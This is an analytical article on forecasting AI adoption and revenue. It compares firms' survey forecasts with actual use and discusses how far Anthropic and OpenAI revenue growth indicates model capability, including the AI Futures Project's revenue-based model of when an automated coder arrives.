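The forecast for the full-year average can't be scored until the year ends. Other spending data suggest that $1 million was a cautious forecast. Token spending on Ramp rose 13-fold in the year to January 2026, and Anthropic's customers that spend at least $100,000 a year averaged about $2.2 million. However, neither figure measures contracts on Ramp. If customers move from fixed contracts to paying by usage, the average contract could stay below $1 million even as total spending rises sharply.

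The average contract value is also hard to predict, because a single large contract can change it substantially. If nine contracts are worth $100,000 each and a tenth is worth $4.4 million, the average is $530,000. Another $4.4 million contract would raise the average to about $880,000, although the typical contract would still be worth $100,000.

Ramp's broader forecast in the same article, that business spending on AI would keep increasing, was right. In its spring 2026 report, Ramp contrasts this growth with an older prediction that AI would become a commodity and spending would level off as token prices fell toward zero.

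### Firms' forecasts of their own use

Firms' own six-month forecasts have been more accurate. Highfill and Samuels found in *AI Expectations and Outcomes* that, on average, firms' expectations in the Census survey came within 2 percentage points of actual use. Accuracy varied greatly by industry, according to *Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use*, a summary from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis.

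An average error of 2 points sounds small, but fewer than one firm in ten used AI for most of the period. A fairer test compares firms' expectations with a forecast of no change:

| Forecast made | Firms expected | Result six months later | No-change forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2023 | Growth of more than 25% | Growth of 14% | Growth of 0% |
| Beginning of 2025 | About 9% of firms | About 9% | About 7% |
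| Fourth quarter of 2025 | A little over 20% | Slightly above 21% | About 18% |

The second row draws on the Federal Reserve staff note, which found adoption in line with expectations by the end of June 2025. In 2023, firms' expectations were at best slightly more accurate than assuming no change. The two later forecasts were clearly more accurate than assuming no change.

Highfill and Samuels describe the pattern as a learning curve. Adoption at first grew more slowly than firms expected, then briefly faster, and recently at about the expected rate. Firms may well have learned to judge their own needs, but the data don't prove it. An average forecast can also look accurate because firms' errors cancel out. TechInformed reports that firms in finance and in professional services still underestimated how much their AI use would grow by the second quarter of 2026. Other industries must therefore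 have overestimated theirs or been close.

Firms answering the Census Bureau's special AI questions between November 2025 and January 2026 expected adoption to reach 22% within six months, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*. The rate was 19.8% in early May and 21.7% in July, so this forecast was slightly high.

Firms' plans are much less useful for predicting AI's economic effects. Highfill and Samuels also compared early adopters' reasons for using AI in 2016 to 2018 with what later happened in their industries. In industries where these firms more often wanted to expand their range of goods or services, productivity later grew relatively faster. Where they wanted to automate tasks, labor's contribution to output growth did not fall by a statistically significant amount. The data cover whole industries, so effects at the firms that used AI may not show up.

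### From revenue to capability

Some forecasters use revenue to judge how capable AI is, as well as how widely it has spread. You and Bye argue that revenue is a practical measure of usefulness, since customers now pay almost $10 billion a month to use Claude and GPT models. Payment is good evidence that buyers expect some benefit, including on tasks that no benchmark covers. It is weaker evidence of what the models can do, because revenue can also grow when more people start using an unchanged model.

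You and Bye call these two sources of growth progress and diffusion. Suppose an AI company has 100 customers who each pay $1,000, and its revenue triples to $300,000 in a year. It may have sold the same model to 300 customers (diffusion), or a much better model to the original 100 for $3,000 each (progress). Growth from diffusion ends when everyone who wants the model has it, while growth from progress can last as long as models improve.

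A third possibility is that each major improvement starts a new S-curve. ChatGPT's release fits this. OpenAI's revenue was about $28 million in 2022 and reached a run rate of $1 billion in 2023, then its growth slowed to threefold in 2024. Coding agents may have started another curve in late 2025. The combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic grew 3.1-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual pace of 7.5-fold in the first eight months of 2026.

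Anthropic's filing gives some evidence of where its growth came from. FutureSearch reports that the company's net revenue retention was about 900%, meaning that existing customers spent about nine times as much in total as they had a year earlier. Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose about twelvefold in the year to the third quarter. If the retention figure covers all customers, those from a year earlier provided nearly three-quarters of third-quarter revenue.

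So most of Anthropic's growth did not come from firms buying its models for the first time. That fits the view that better models drive revenue, but it doesn't rule out diffusion, because AI can also spread within a company, from one team of programmers to the next.

The simplest way to turn revenue into a forecast of AI's future importance is to extend the trend until it covers most of the world economy. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) started with frontier AI companies' revenue of about $20 billion, assumed it would keep growing 4.1-fold a year, and reached $100 trillion around the end of 2031. The research group gave the result some weight but pointed out that every previous fast-growing technology sector eventually leveled off. The group also didn't know what level of revenue would correspond to human-level AI. A similar calculation by You and Bye, with threefold annual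 growth, takes about six years, but they say it is not a reasonable forecast.

### A model linking revenue to automated coding

The AI Futures Project has since built revenue into a more detailed model for predicting when an "Automated Coder" will arrive. This is an AI so good at programming that the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) explains the method.

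The model relates the leading AI company's run rate to the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. So far, revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index:

revenue = current revenue × 10^(points gained ÷ 15)

The forecasters then guess how much revenue the leading company would have when it first built an Automated Coder, and calculate when the index would reach the matching score. Since the index has been rising by about 15 points a year, the formula by itself implies that revenue grows tenfold a year. The forecasters expect a slowdown and use a current rate of five- to sevenfold.

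The guess about revenue turns out to matter less than the growth rate. Starting from Anthropic's $81 billion, with two invented thresholds and constant growth, the waiting times are:

| Yearly growth in revenue | Years to $1 trillion | Years to $3 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Tenfold | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| Sixfold | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| Twofold | 3.6 | 5.2 |

Tripling the threshold delays the forecast date by only about six months if revenue grows tenfold or sixfold a year. If revenue only doubles each year, the date is more than two years later at either threshold. Anthropic's growth rate has varied too much within 2026 to forecast a precise date from revenue yet.

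The forecasters give more weight to another method, which estimates how much AI speeds up programmers' work, because they think an Automated Coder's speedup is clearer than the revenue that would accompany it. One of them was struck that revenue, the speedup method and an older method based on the length of coding tasks all gave nearly the same date. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same people chose the inputs for all three methods. They acknowledge that they may have unconsciously picked values that confirmed their existing views.

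Respondents to the AI Digest survey forecast benchmark scores more accurately than revenue. Their median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the best model scored 40.7%. On a test of software engineering, their median forecast was 88% and the result was 80.9%. Revenue was nearly double what they expected. Someone who had known the benchmark scores in advance could therefore still have made a poor forecast of revenue.

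### Why revenue can mislead about capability

Revenue lags behind new capabilities because companies need time to test a model, approve a budget and change how people work. Even if models stopped improving tomorrow, You and Bye expect revenue to keep growing for a while. A forecaster who relied on revenue would then think models were still improving months or years after they had stopped.

Limited computing capacity can cause a similar delay. Anthropic says it has not had enough, according to FutureSearch, and large additions are due by the end of 2026. If customers are waiting for capacity, revenue will jump when it arrives, even if the models have not improved.

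One company's revenue also reflects its success against rivals. Anthropic's run rate grew about sevenfold from the end of 2025 to the end of July 2026, partly because it was gaining customers faster than OpenAI. You and Bye reduce this problem by adding the two companies' revenue together, which gives growth of about 3.5-fold by August. The AI Futures Project's model uses the revenue of whichever company leads, so it is more affected by changes in market share.

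Falling prices can lower revenue even while models improve and customers use them more. The AI Futures Project notes that profit margins on running models and the share of computing power a company devotes to customers also affect revenue, independently of capability.

Forecasts can also be wrong because spending is concentrated among large customers. According to FutureSearch, about 250 customers each spend more than $10 million a year with Anthropic. Several of them could change their budgets for reasons unrelated to the models' abilities, such as a fall in their own share prices.

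A few large buyers have little effect on the adoption rate, but the rate becomes less informative as it nears 100%. Suppose a new model doubles the odds that a firm pays for AI. Among restaurants and hotels on Ramp, where 33% of firms paid in September 2026, the rate would rise by about 17 points. It would rise by 9 points among information firms, where 79.9% paid, and by only one point if the starting rate were 98%. A change that small would be hard to distinguish from the revisions Ramp makes to its figures.
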